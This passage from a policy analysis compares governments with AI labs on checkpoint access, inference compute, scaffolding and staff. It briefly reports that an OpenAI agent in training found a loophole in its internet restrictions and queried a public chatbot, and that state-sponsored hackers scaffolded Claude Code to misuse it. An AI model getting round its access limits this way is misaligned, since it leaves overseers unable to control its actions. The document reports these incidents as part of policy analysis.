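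With a constant doubling time, a fixed lag always leaves outsiders behind by the same factor. That factor grows if progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with the AI Futures model's forecast of how much AI will speed up software research. The first three columns of figures below come from the post, including the question marks, and the last divides the insiders' speed-up by the outsiders'.

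| Forecast date and milestone | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders' speed-up, 3 months behind | Outsiders' speed-up, 6 months behind | Insiders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: AI automates coding | 2.8 | 2? | 1.5? | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| February 2029: AI outdoes top human experts | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 |
| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 189 |

The author expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders will mostly work in fields that AI speeds up less than it does software research. This is true of most government work, such as diplomacy and the courts, which require consultation and hearings, but less true of a cyber agency's work. The table's bigger weakness is that its 2029 rows depend on a runaway acceleration that nobody has observed. If that happened, a six-month lag that was a nuisance in 2026 would mean the lab had something close to a different technology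 from the government's.

There is little measured evidence of differences between checkpoints. In April 2026 AISI had Mythos Preview attack a practice range, a simulated computer network that an attacker must work through step by step. The model finished 3 runs out of 10. In May a newer checkpoint finished 6 out of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time.

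The result still matters for drafting a right of access, because both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview and a lab could satisfy a contract for "Mythos Preview" by providing the older one. AISI, a government body, tested both, so labs can share a newer checkpoint quickly when they choose to.

### AI research by AI

A lab can use its best model to help build the next one by having it write training code, run experiments, produce practice problems and grade the new model's answers. According to Axios, Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant part in supervising training, and the training run used more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. A government with a copy of the same model could ask it for ideas about better training, but it would need a comparable stock of chips and the lab's code and data to test them.

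This gives labs a reason to keep good research models for themselves. The forecasts of internal deployment mentioned earlier come from interviews with 25 researchers in Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twelve mentioned the wish not to help competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One of them estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a waste.

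As reasons for release, ten researchers cited the need for revenue and seven cited the chance that the state would step in. One predicted that the FBI would raid a lab that kept such a model to itself. Field and colleagues add that by "internal" models, the researchers generally meant models withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts are a better guide to the range of arguments than to opinion in the field.

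Anthropic has published the most specific figure on how much research AI now does. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to the company's R&D Automation Index. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no one outside the company has replicated them.

The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26 per cent that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent. Still, Claude can lead a large share of the work and speed it up only modestly when people have to choose experiments, wait for chips and judge results.

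OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its framework for dangerous capabilities, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The phrase "externally released" does not rule out that an internal model reached the threshold earlier. OpenAI also used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before release, under controls similar to those for customers.

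Other evidence suggests that the acceleration has been limited so far. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month as the index, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Field and colleagues defined a self-sustaining loop for their interviewees as one in which each AI builds a better successor, faster than the last time, without needing further human intervention.

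Anthropic has the best data but also a commercial interest in impressing investors, so its finding against a doubling deserves more weight than its finding of 26 per cent. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that Anthropic's models do a fast-growing share of its research but have so far had much less effect on how quickly better models arrive.

The effect of a three-month lag could grow within the life of a single government contract. If AI that helps build AI doubled the pace of progress, the doubling time for task length would fall from four months to two, and the lag would leave a government behind by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7. The leading lab's advantage would also grow, a dynamic *AI Behind Closed Doors* calls "winner takes all". Academics among Field's interviewees doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the labs did. The lab researchers see the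 work more closely, but their employers promise such growth.

### A right to every internal checkpoint

The obvious remedy is to give the government a right to each checkpoint when the lab gets it. Such a right is hard to draft because a lab saves many checkpoints and most have no practical use. The right has to begin at some recognisable event, and the two OpenAI cases show that the choice of event matters a great deal.

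| When the right begins | The mathematics model in October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Not covered | Not covered | The lab chooses the date |
| First internal use for real work | Covered if solving open problems counts as work | Covered if staff did more than test it | The lab can describe work as testing |
| First serious evaluation | Covered | Covered | The model may be unreliable and have few safeguards |
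| Every saved checkpoint | Covered | Covered | Many useless copies, each a target for thieves |

A rule that starts at "deployment" would have a vague boundary. *AI Behind Closed Doors* defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read literally, that would let a lab escape the rule by sharing the model with one contractor. The same primer reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some explicitly mention internal use. Legislators can therefore borrow existing wording, though the duties to report internal models remain patchy.

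Evaluation is the harder case, because a capable model can produce something valuable while staff are only testing it. OpenAI found the disproof of Erdős's conjecture that way, and it described the October manuscripts as the product of an evaluation. A model in training can also act outside the lab before anyone has decided to deploy it. Digital Trends reported that in September one of OpenAI's agents found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and that the company then halted training of its most powerful models. A lab could also use a checkpoint only to grade other models' answers, without any employee typing a question into it.

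A workable rule might require the lab to give the government a checkpoint within, say, two weeks of first using it for anything other than testing, such as writing code that the lab keeps, producing training data, supervising another model or solving a problem whose answer has value. At a four-month doubling time, a two-week lag puts the government behind by a factor of less than 1.1, and at a one-month doubling time by only about 1.4. Prompt delivery therefore protects a government against faster progress much better than a promise of access "before release".

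Agencies would often be wise not to use such a checkpoint. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model may be less trustworthy, and an early checkpoint may lack the safeguards that keep an agent within its task. A government could have a small team examine new checkpoints on an isolated network to see whether insiders had gained an important new ability, while ordinary agencies waited some months for a tested version to use in their daily work. This would also limit the number of sites from which a thief could steal the weights.

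Pauses can shrink or widen the gap, depending on what stops. With a four-month doubling time, a government that is three months behind trails by a factor of 1.7. If the lab stops improving its models for a month while the government continues to receive those already built, the lag falls to the equivalent of two months and the factor to 1.4. If the lab stops releases for a month but continues training, the lag grows to four months and the factor to 2.

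Real pauses can combine a halt in training with a delay in release. OpenAI briefly halted training in the autumn and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers also waited almost two months between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, but unlike the training halt, the cancellation did not hold back OpenAI's own frontier. Even during a training halt, staff can keep designing better training methods and apply them all at once when training resumes. For a pause to narrow the gap between a government and the lab, the government would have to keep receiving models during it and know which work had stopped.

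Even if the lab delivers every checkpoint on time, it still decides what to train next, and the government cannot train the next model itself. If the two had a dispute and deliveries stopped, the government would start out even with the lab but, at a four-month doubling time, would be behind by a factor of 8 a year later.

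## How much inference compute each side can use

Even if a government always receives the same checkpoint that the lab's own staff use, the lab could still get much more work out of the model because it has many more chips. With more inference compute, a user can run more copies of the model at once, let each copy work longer, or make more attempts at the same problem.

### More copies

To find how many copies a user can run, divide the user's total token capacity by the tokens each copy needs:

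copies = total tokens per hour ÷ tokens per copy per hour

A lab that can process 30 billion tokens an hour can run 30,000 agents at once if each uses a million tokens an hour, counting everything it reads and rereads. That is roughly the number of agents on Anthropic's internal platform. A government with 1 per cent of the lab's capacity can run 300. If the lab's agents could search all of a country's tax and benefits software for security flaws in a week, the government's would need 100 weeks, or almost two years.

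That comparison assumes the work can be split among many agents running at once. Work on thousands of separate programs can be, but an agent breaking into a single network has to finish one step before it can plan the next, so a thousand copies will not finish a thousand times sooner. Other jobs are too small to need many agents. An official who wants a draft treaty checked overnight may need only a dozen, so 300 would work as well as 30,000.

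### More attempts

A model that usually fails at a problem may succeed if it tries often enough. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1-(1-p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
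| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the lab and the government each have a week to search the same 1,000 programs, each containing one serious flaw. One attempt on a program takes an agent 50 hours and has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw. The government's 300 agents can make about one attempt per program and would find about 10 flaws. The lab's 30,000 agents can make about 100 attempts per program and would find about 630.

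If the government cares about only one of those programs, it can make all 1,000 attempts on that one and will almost certainly find the flaw. If it splits them evenly among the ten most important programs, its chance of finding the flaw in each is 63 per cent, the same as the lab's. A shortage of compute therefore harms a government most when it has many things to check and cannot tell which ones matter.

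### When more attempts do not help

The formula gives an upper limit, and Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that real success rates fall below it whenever a model finds some problems easier than others. If a model has a 2 per cent chance per attempt at half the problems and no chance at the rest, its average is 1 per cent. The formula then gives 63 per cent of problems solved after 100 attempts at each, but the model will have solved 43 per cent, and more attempts can never raise that above 50 per cent.

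In a small test with an older model, a second run mostly solved the same problems as the first. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematical problems in each of two runs. Together the runs solved eight, but they should have solved about 11 if the model had had the same chance at every problem. Epoch AI also ran GPT-5, rather than GPT-5 Pro, 32 times on a broader set of problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* concluded that 100 more attempts would not uncover a "gold mine" of further solutions.

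Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the attempts. That is easy for a proof that a computer can check, or for an attack on a test machine, which either gets in or does not. It is much harder for a forecast of what a foreign leader will do. Without a way to check, the usual method is to take the model's most common answer, which can be less accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost always be wrong. Bay and Yearick found that such votes settle within a few dozen attempts.

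A lab's extra compute therefore helps less in diplomacy or intelligence analysis than in mathematics and software. Attempts against a live opponent also affect each other's chances of success. An attacker who tries to break into the same ministry a hundred times will alert its security staff well before the last attempt, although one with a copy of the ministry's software can practise in private.

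### One long attempt or many short ones

A user with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between giving them all to one copy of a model and dividing them among several. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from AISI, gave six models far more tokens than testers normally allow. They compared one attempt that could use the full number of tokens with ten attempts that shared the same total.

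| Test | Usual and raised budget per attempt | Gain in points from the raised budget | Solved by one long attempt | Solved by at least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M to 10M tokens | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |
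| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |

Letting the models work longer helped most in mathematics and expert knowledge. It hardly helped with medical advice, where they soon stopped adding anything new. The ten short attempts scored well there only because the test counts a success if any one of the ten is good enough, and a doctor would still have to pick out the good one.

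Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On the mathematics problems, three of the newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though the set had only 12 problems. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It found that agents kept improving throughout, but at the largest budgets, starting over helped more than continuing the old attempt. A sensible user would let each copy work until its progress slows and then start over, and both the long runs and the restarts use compute.

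The returns to further attempts shrink quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small model about 100 times on each of 12 long tasks, with 12 hours per run. Fifty runs achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that a hundred did. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of ten attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.5 for a hundred attempts and 3.2 for a thousand.

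One of the tasks was to attack a web browser, with progress scored from 0 to 16. A single agent averaged 3.75, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The formula predicts that the best of a hundred agents would score about 5.6, so using a hundred times as much compute would add less than two points.

The same hundred agents did better when they were split into ten teams of ten whose members shared notes. Over all 12 tasks, the best team scored 27 per cent higher on average than the best of a hundred agents working alone. In one task, which asked for a long mathematical proof in Lean, the best team scored 55 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19. At equal cost, teams of the small model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, on four of the eight tasks where Wang and colleagues could compare them. A government short of compute can therefore make up some of the difference by organising its agents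 well, at least where a computer can score the results.

### What a larger budget bought in mathematics

Epoch AI also has the clearest public evidence of what one current model can do at different budgets. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all unsolved in August 2026. They set a limit of $300 and 72 hours and accepted only proofs that passed a check in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

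The run also tested a larger budget by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its costs at a cheaper model's rates, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued to about $550. The larger budget produced one more solution, which cost $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

They then made more attempts, many with larger budgets. Astra solved five problems in all, for a total of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but succeeded in only two of four, one of three and one of three attempts at the other three. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems all failed. Adamczewski and Bloom did not run these extra attempts systematically, so the attempts show only roughly how results vary and are not a measured curve.

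The 172 failures do not prove that Astra cannot solve those problems. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 172 would still have an 18 per cent chance of failing. At that success rate, a lab that made 100 attempts at each problem would solve 63 per cent of them. Epoch's total is roughly $1,100 per completed attempt, so 100 attempts at each of the 63 unsolved problems would cost about $7 million, which few governments would find expensive for a question they cared about.

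A better model may need less compute to solve the same problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. The solutions in that release came from the unreleased mathematics model, which used a modest amount of compute for its average result. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI did not work under Epoch's rules and may have used far more compute on the hardest problems. Still, it suggests that an agency using Astra with a lot of compute could have trailed insiders using a newer model with a modest amount.

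### What a larger budget bought in hacking

Performance on cyber tasks improves more steadily with extra tokens. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, both on practice ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the person running the model needed no particular skill to get that gain.

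Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that each doubling of the time a skilled person would need for a task multiplied the tokens an agent needed by about 1.6 to 2. The 32-step attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI reported in April that, with 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. McFadyen and colleagues found that the performance of the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, which finished 6 of 10 runs, levelled off before it had used 100 million tokens. By then it was completing most of the steps, so it had little room to improve.

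AISI also estimated the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so models given 20 times the tokens could complete tasks seven times as long. If this length doubles every four months, a government that ran a current model with 2.5 million tokens per task would do about as well as one that ran a model 11 months older with 50 million.

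Extra tokens can also make up for an older or weaker model. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Running a single task with the larger budget costs little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. Those figures are for models from late 2025, and Astra costs far more to run, but any national government can afford to let a model work on one important task for as long as it keeps making progress. But ten such runs on each of 100,000 programs would cost about $10 million at the old prices and would need 50 trillion tokens of capacity if every run used its full allowance. A government with the 300 agents in the earlier example would need about 19 years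 to process that many tokens, however much it was willing to pay.

### The April 2026 dispute over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic proposed giving roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the 50 or so that already had it. The White House objected, mainly over security, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model.

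The evidence for that fear is thin, because nobody in government made the compute argument on the record. The Journal based its account of the objection on unnamed people familiar with the matter, only one of whom mentioned computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that an anonymous administration official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan.

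White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, speculated that a shortage of computing power was one reason for Mythos's limited release. An Anthropic spokesperson later told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*), but the company gave no figures and had a commercial reason to reassure customers and investors. Anthropic had recently signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more computing power, but the projects would take time to come online.

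Both sides could have been right, because a company may have enough capacity on an average day but too little when all its customers want to search their own software at once. This is likely just after someone announces a dangerous new flaw.

If the anonymous account is accurate, officials treated the government as one customer among many, whose service might slow down as others joined. The government had access to the model but no guaranteed share of the chips. The officials' solution was to keep other organisations out. The first 50 organisations included operators of critical infrastructure, so protecting an agency's speed this way could leave a power company or a bank without the model it needed to find flaws in its own systems.

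### What each side owns

Token capacity would be the best basis for comparing a government with a lab, but outsiders usually have to rely on chip counts. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the US government uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, has 44,544 processors suited to AI. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded British machine in Bristol, has 5,448, about one-eighteenth as many as OpenAI used for that single training run. Chips differ in speed, so these counts give only a rough comparison of computing power.

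These comparisons still make governments look better off than they are. El Capitan's owners would have to set aside weapons research to run a language model on it, and scientists from many fields share Isambard-AI. A government would also have to divide its agents among far more people. The US federal government employs about two million civilians, so 300 agents would come to one for every 6,700 employees, while a lab divides its internal agents among a few thousand staff.

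Governments can build more computing capacity. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia processors at Argonne National Laboratory. A machine of that size would rival the cluster that trained Astra, but not the total capacity a leading lab uses. The department also intends it for science. Agencies that want to run a model on secret material need chips inside a classified network, so they cannot use a commercial data centre's spare capacity when demand is high.

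### Buying or claiming priority

Instead of owning chips, a government can rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as labs do for much of their own, or pay the lab to run the model. At Epoch's cost of roughly $1,100 per attempt, $100 million a year would pay for about 90,000 long attempts at hard problems with Astra, or about 240 a day.

Money is less useful for getting compute quickly, because data centres take years to build and other customers will be bidding for the same chips in a crisis. Priority can help, since labs can favour certain users when computing power is short, as the Wall Street Journal noted in its report on Mythos. If a lab refuses, a government may be able to demand priority by law.

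Priority access does not, however, give the government a large share of the compute. If its contract covers 300 agents, priority keeps all 300 running on a busy day but does not let it run any more. A fixed allocation also shrinks relative to the lab's own use as the lab grows. If the lab doubles its internal use from 30,000 agents to 60,000, the government's 300 agents fall from 1 per cent of that number to half of 1 per cent, without anyone breaking the contract.

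The government could instead be guaranteed a share of what the lab's own staff use, such as at least a tenth of their tokens on the same model. A lab might understate that use to save money, so auditors would have to check its figures against the cloud companies' records. The government would also have to pay for capacity that sat idle most of the time, as it does for fire engines. If the lab owned the chips, it could switch them off during the dispute that made the government need them.

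### The lab's other uses for its chips

A lab cannot use all its chips against a government, because it also needs them to train new models and serve paying customers. Suppose it uses 50 per cent of its compute for training, 40 per cent for customers and 10 per cent for its own staff. A government with 1 per cent as much compute as the whole lab then has a tenth as much as the staff, so its disadvantage is tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

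The lab can change those proportions quickly, however. It could raise its internal share from 10 to 60 per cent by pausing a training run for a weekend. The chips it keeps for training also benefit the lab, since they produce the next model.

Executives who wanted to use the model against the state would find such a shift hard to hide. Engineers would ask why their training run had stopped, or, if the chips came from customers instead, the customers would complain about slow service. A small group could probably use only the chips it could divert quietly. But even 2 per cent of the lab's chips would be twice what the government had, and few people might notice them missing. Regular reports on how a lab divides its compute, checked against the cloud companies' bills, might therefore protect a government better than a few thousand more chips of its own.

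## Tools built around the model and the people who use them

A government with the lab's newest checkpoint and a large share of its chips could run the model as fast as the lab does. To get useful work out of the model, the government would also need software that connects it to government records and programs, and staff who can choose the tasks and act on the results. Labs already have such software and staff for their own work.

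### How a scaffold works

A model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or run a program until someone builds a scaffold around it. Suppose a benefits agency wants to find out why its payment software sometimes pays people twice. With a scaffold, the work might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model its goal, which is to find the cause and propose a repair, and a list of tools it may use, such as searching the code or running a test.
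2. The model asks for a search of every place where the software issues a payment. The scaffold runs the search and returns the results.
3. The model guesses that the error happens when someone changes address on payday. The scaffold saves this guess in a notes file, because the job will soon involve more text than the model can process at once.
4. The model writes a test in which an invented claimant moves house on payday, and the scaffold runs it on a copy of the software.
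5. The invented claimant gets only one payment. The model notes that the guess was wrong and tests a change of bank account instead, which does produce two payments.
6. The model writes a repair and the scaffold runs all the tests again. An official then decides whether to install the repair.

The agency has to supply something at almost every step. Without a copy of the software to test, the model could only guess at the cause. Without the notes, it might repeat the change-of-address test an hour later. If the agency had no tests for its other payments, the repair could stop people's pensions, and nobody would know until the pensioners complained.

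A lab's engineers can connect a model to the company's own code, test systems and records of past errors. If the scaffold fails, they can change it the same afternoon. In a September 2026 passage quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A good model can find flaws in any code it is given, but fixing that many also took tests and engineers with the authority to change the code.

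These connections help a lab mainly with its own work, including AI research. Anthropic could not repair a tax authority's software in the same way unless the authority gave it the code. Insiders planning an attack on the tax authority would also have no copy of the software to practise on unless they stole one.

Some tools are useful on anyone's code. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it runs). In 2024, Big Sleep became the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

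### One model, two scores

The clearest measurement of what a scaffold can add comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score better if they finish levels in fewer moves. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the non-profit ARC Prize published two very different scores for the model on this test.

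Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

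| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
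| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both settings are at maximum. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than it did with the standard harness at any effort level. ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra scored low with the standard harness at low effort, so small differences among the standard harness scores may mean little.

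The Provider Adapter also saved computing power. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, the adapter cut token use by 49 per cent. If the same were true of security work, a government with the worse harness and enough tokens for 300 agents would get about as much done as one with the better harness and enough for 150.

OpenAI had already found the cause while testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent,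 and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

The 37-point gap is better evidence of how much performance a user can lose through a poor set-up than of how far a government would trail a lab. ARC Prize kept its standard harness simple to compare companies' models fairly, and any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can use the features that produced the gap.

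It is also likely to be smaller in most government work. The games have fixed rules and respond to every move at once, whereas an official who changes a housing policy may wait years to learn whether it worked. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Astra only matched Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on its index of coding agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On a test weighted towards economically valuable tasks, Astra did worse than the model it replaced.

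An agency that buys from several labs to avoid depending on one may want a single harness that works with every model. A shared harness makes it easy to switch suppliers, but the agency may lose the special features that each model works best with, as ARC Prize did. Keeping a separate harness for each supplier would avoid that loss but give the agency more software to maintain.

### Scaffolds are cheap to copy

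Researchers knew well before Astra that tools and similar additions could improve a model cheaply. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who later wrote about AI-enabled coups, and three colleagues surveyed these additions, which they called post-training enhancements. They estimated how much more computing power a lab would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Goemans and colleagues cite the same survey as showing that specialised data sets can be worth a thousandfold increase.

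Each of those estimates applies to a particular test, so multiplying them together would not predict what an agency would gain. Labs have also since trained many of the techniques into the models. Goemans and colleagues argue that as models improve, basic tools add less, but complex systems, such as teams of agents with many tools, can add more. A government could therefore have all the standard tools and still fall behind a lab that is better at building complex systems.

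But outsiders can also build complex systems around a model. The Next Web reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level. In autumn 2025, hackers sponsored by the Chinese state built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to misuse it, evidently without Anthropic's cooperation.

Goemans and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a scaffold once people know how it works, though complicated ones still take expertise and inference compute to build and test. Scaffolding is still probably the easiest part of the gap to close, because an agency can copy a design in weeks but needs years to build a data centre.

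An agency can also buy a ready-made scaffold, though the scaffold may arrive later than the model. In September 2026 Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 to agencies through its Claude for Government platform. The platform's desktop version, which includes Claude Code and an office assistant called Cowork, was still in a public trial that had begun in July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*.

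No supplier can sell an agency a finished connection between a model and the agency's own records. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, received access to Mythos but ran only small experiments with it. Officials did not want to send large amounts of sensitive data to a model on someone else's servers, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. CERT-In had the same model as Anthropic's corporate partners but would not use it to scan its most important systems. Running a copy on Indian government hardware would have removed that particular worry.

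Someone also has to decide what an agent may access. Tony Brannum, the chief information security officer at the US Department of Agriculture, said in August that agencies could no longer "just give the agent access to everything" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DOT, USDA See Opportunity in New AI Cyber Reality*). The benefits agency in the example might let the model read the payment code and test a copy, but never let it see real claimants' bank details or issue a payment. Setting these limits for hundreds of old systems takes much longer than installing a scaffold.

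### What access does for people's work

Two studies measured what people achieved with AI, not how well a model did on its own.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a laboratory trial in which they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups attempted a sequence of biology tasks related to building a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

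The trial is weak evidence that AI does not help. Only about nine people across both groups finished, so the trial would more likely than not have missed a real doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better at growing cells, one of the individual tasks, though chance could explain that too.

The trial is not very relevant to an ordinary ministry, because most officials there work at desks, know their field and can now use much better models. It is more relevant to a public laboratory or an inspection agency, where someone may understand a written procedure perfectly and still contaminate a sample.

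Software development is closer to what a ministry would do with AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Besides writing code, developers have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it.

A simple calculation can reproduce the difference. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 are spent writing code. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the release takes about 77 hours, so the team can produce 30 per cent more releases. Suppose that in a ministry only 10 of every 100 hours are spent writing code, because lawyers, security officers and a procurement board must also approve each release. The same AI would raise the ministry's output by about 7 per cent.

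The calculation shows how a ministry and a lab could use the same model equally well and get different results, although the figures for hours are invented and "coding activity" is not the same as speed. Some of the ministry's extra stages are useful, because a faulty update to a benefits system can leave people without rent money, which is more serious than the annoyance a faulty chatbot update may cause. To match a lab's speed, a government would have to shorten its checks without letting more such errors through.

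### Staff inside labs and governments

Governments do not lack technical staff overall. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, banks and power plants, has about as many employees as a leading lab. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 posts, about a quarter of CISA's staff, which implies a total staff of roughly 3,000. CISA had already lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. Its acting director has since told employees it plans to hire again.

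The bigger difference is in what the staff know. A lab's engineers use its newest models every day and learn which instructions work and which errors to expect. When a model behaves oddly, they can ask the colleague who trained it. CISA's staff know much more about how federal networks fail, but they have had less time with the models.

The government employees who know frontier models best tend to work in testing bodies. Britain's AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These testers do not run tax or benefits systems. If 100 British testers each spent a month a year helping other departments, that would equal about eight full-time advisers for the entire government.

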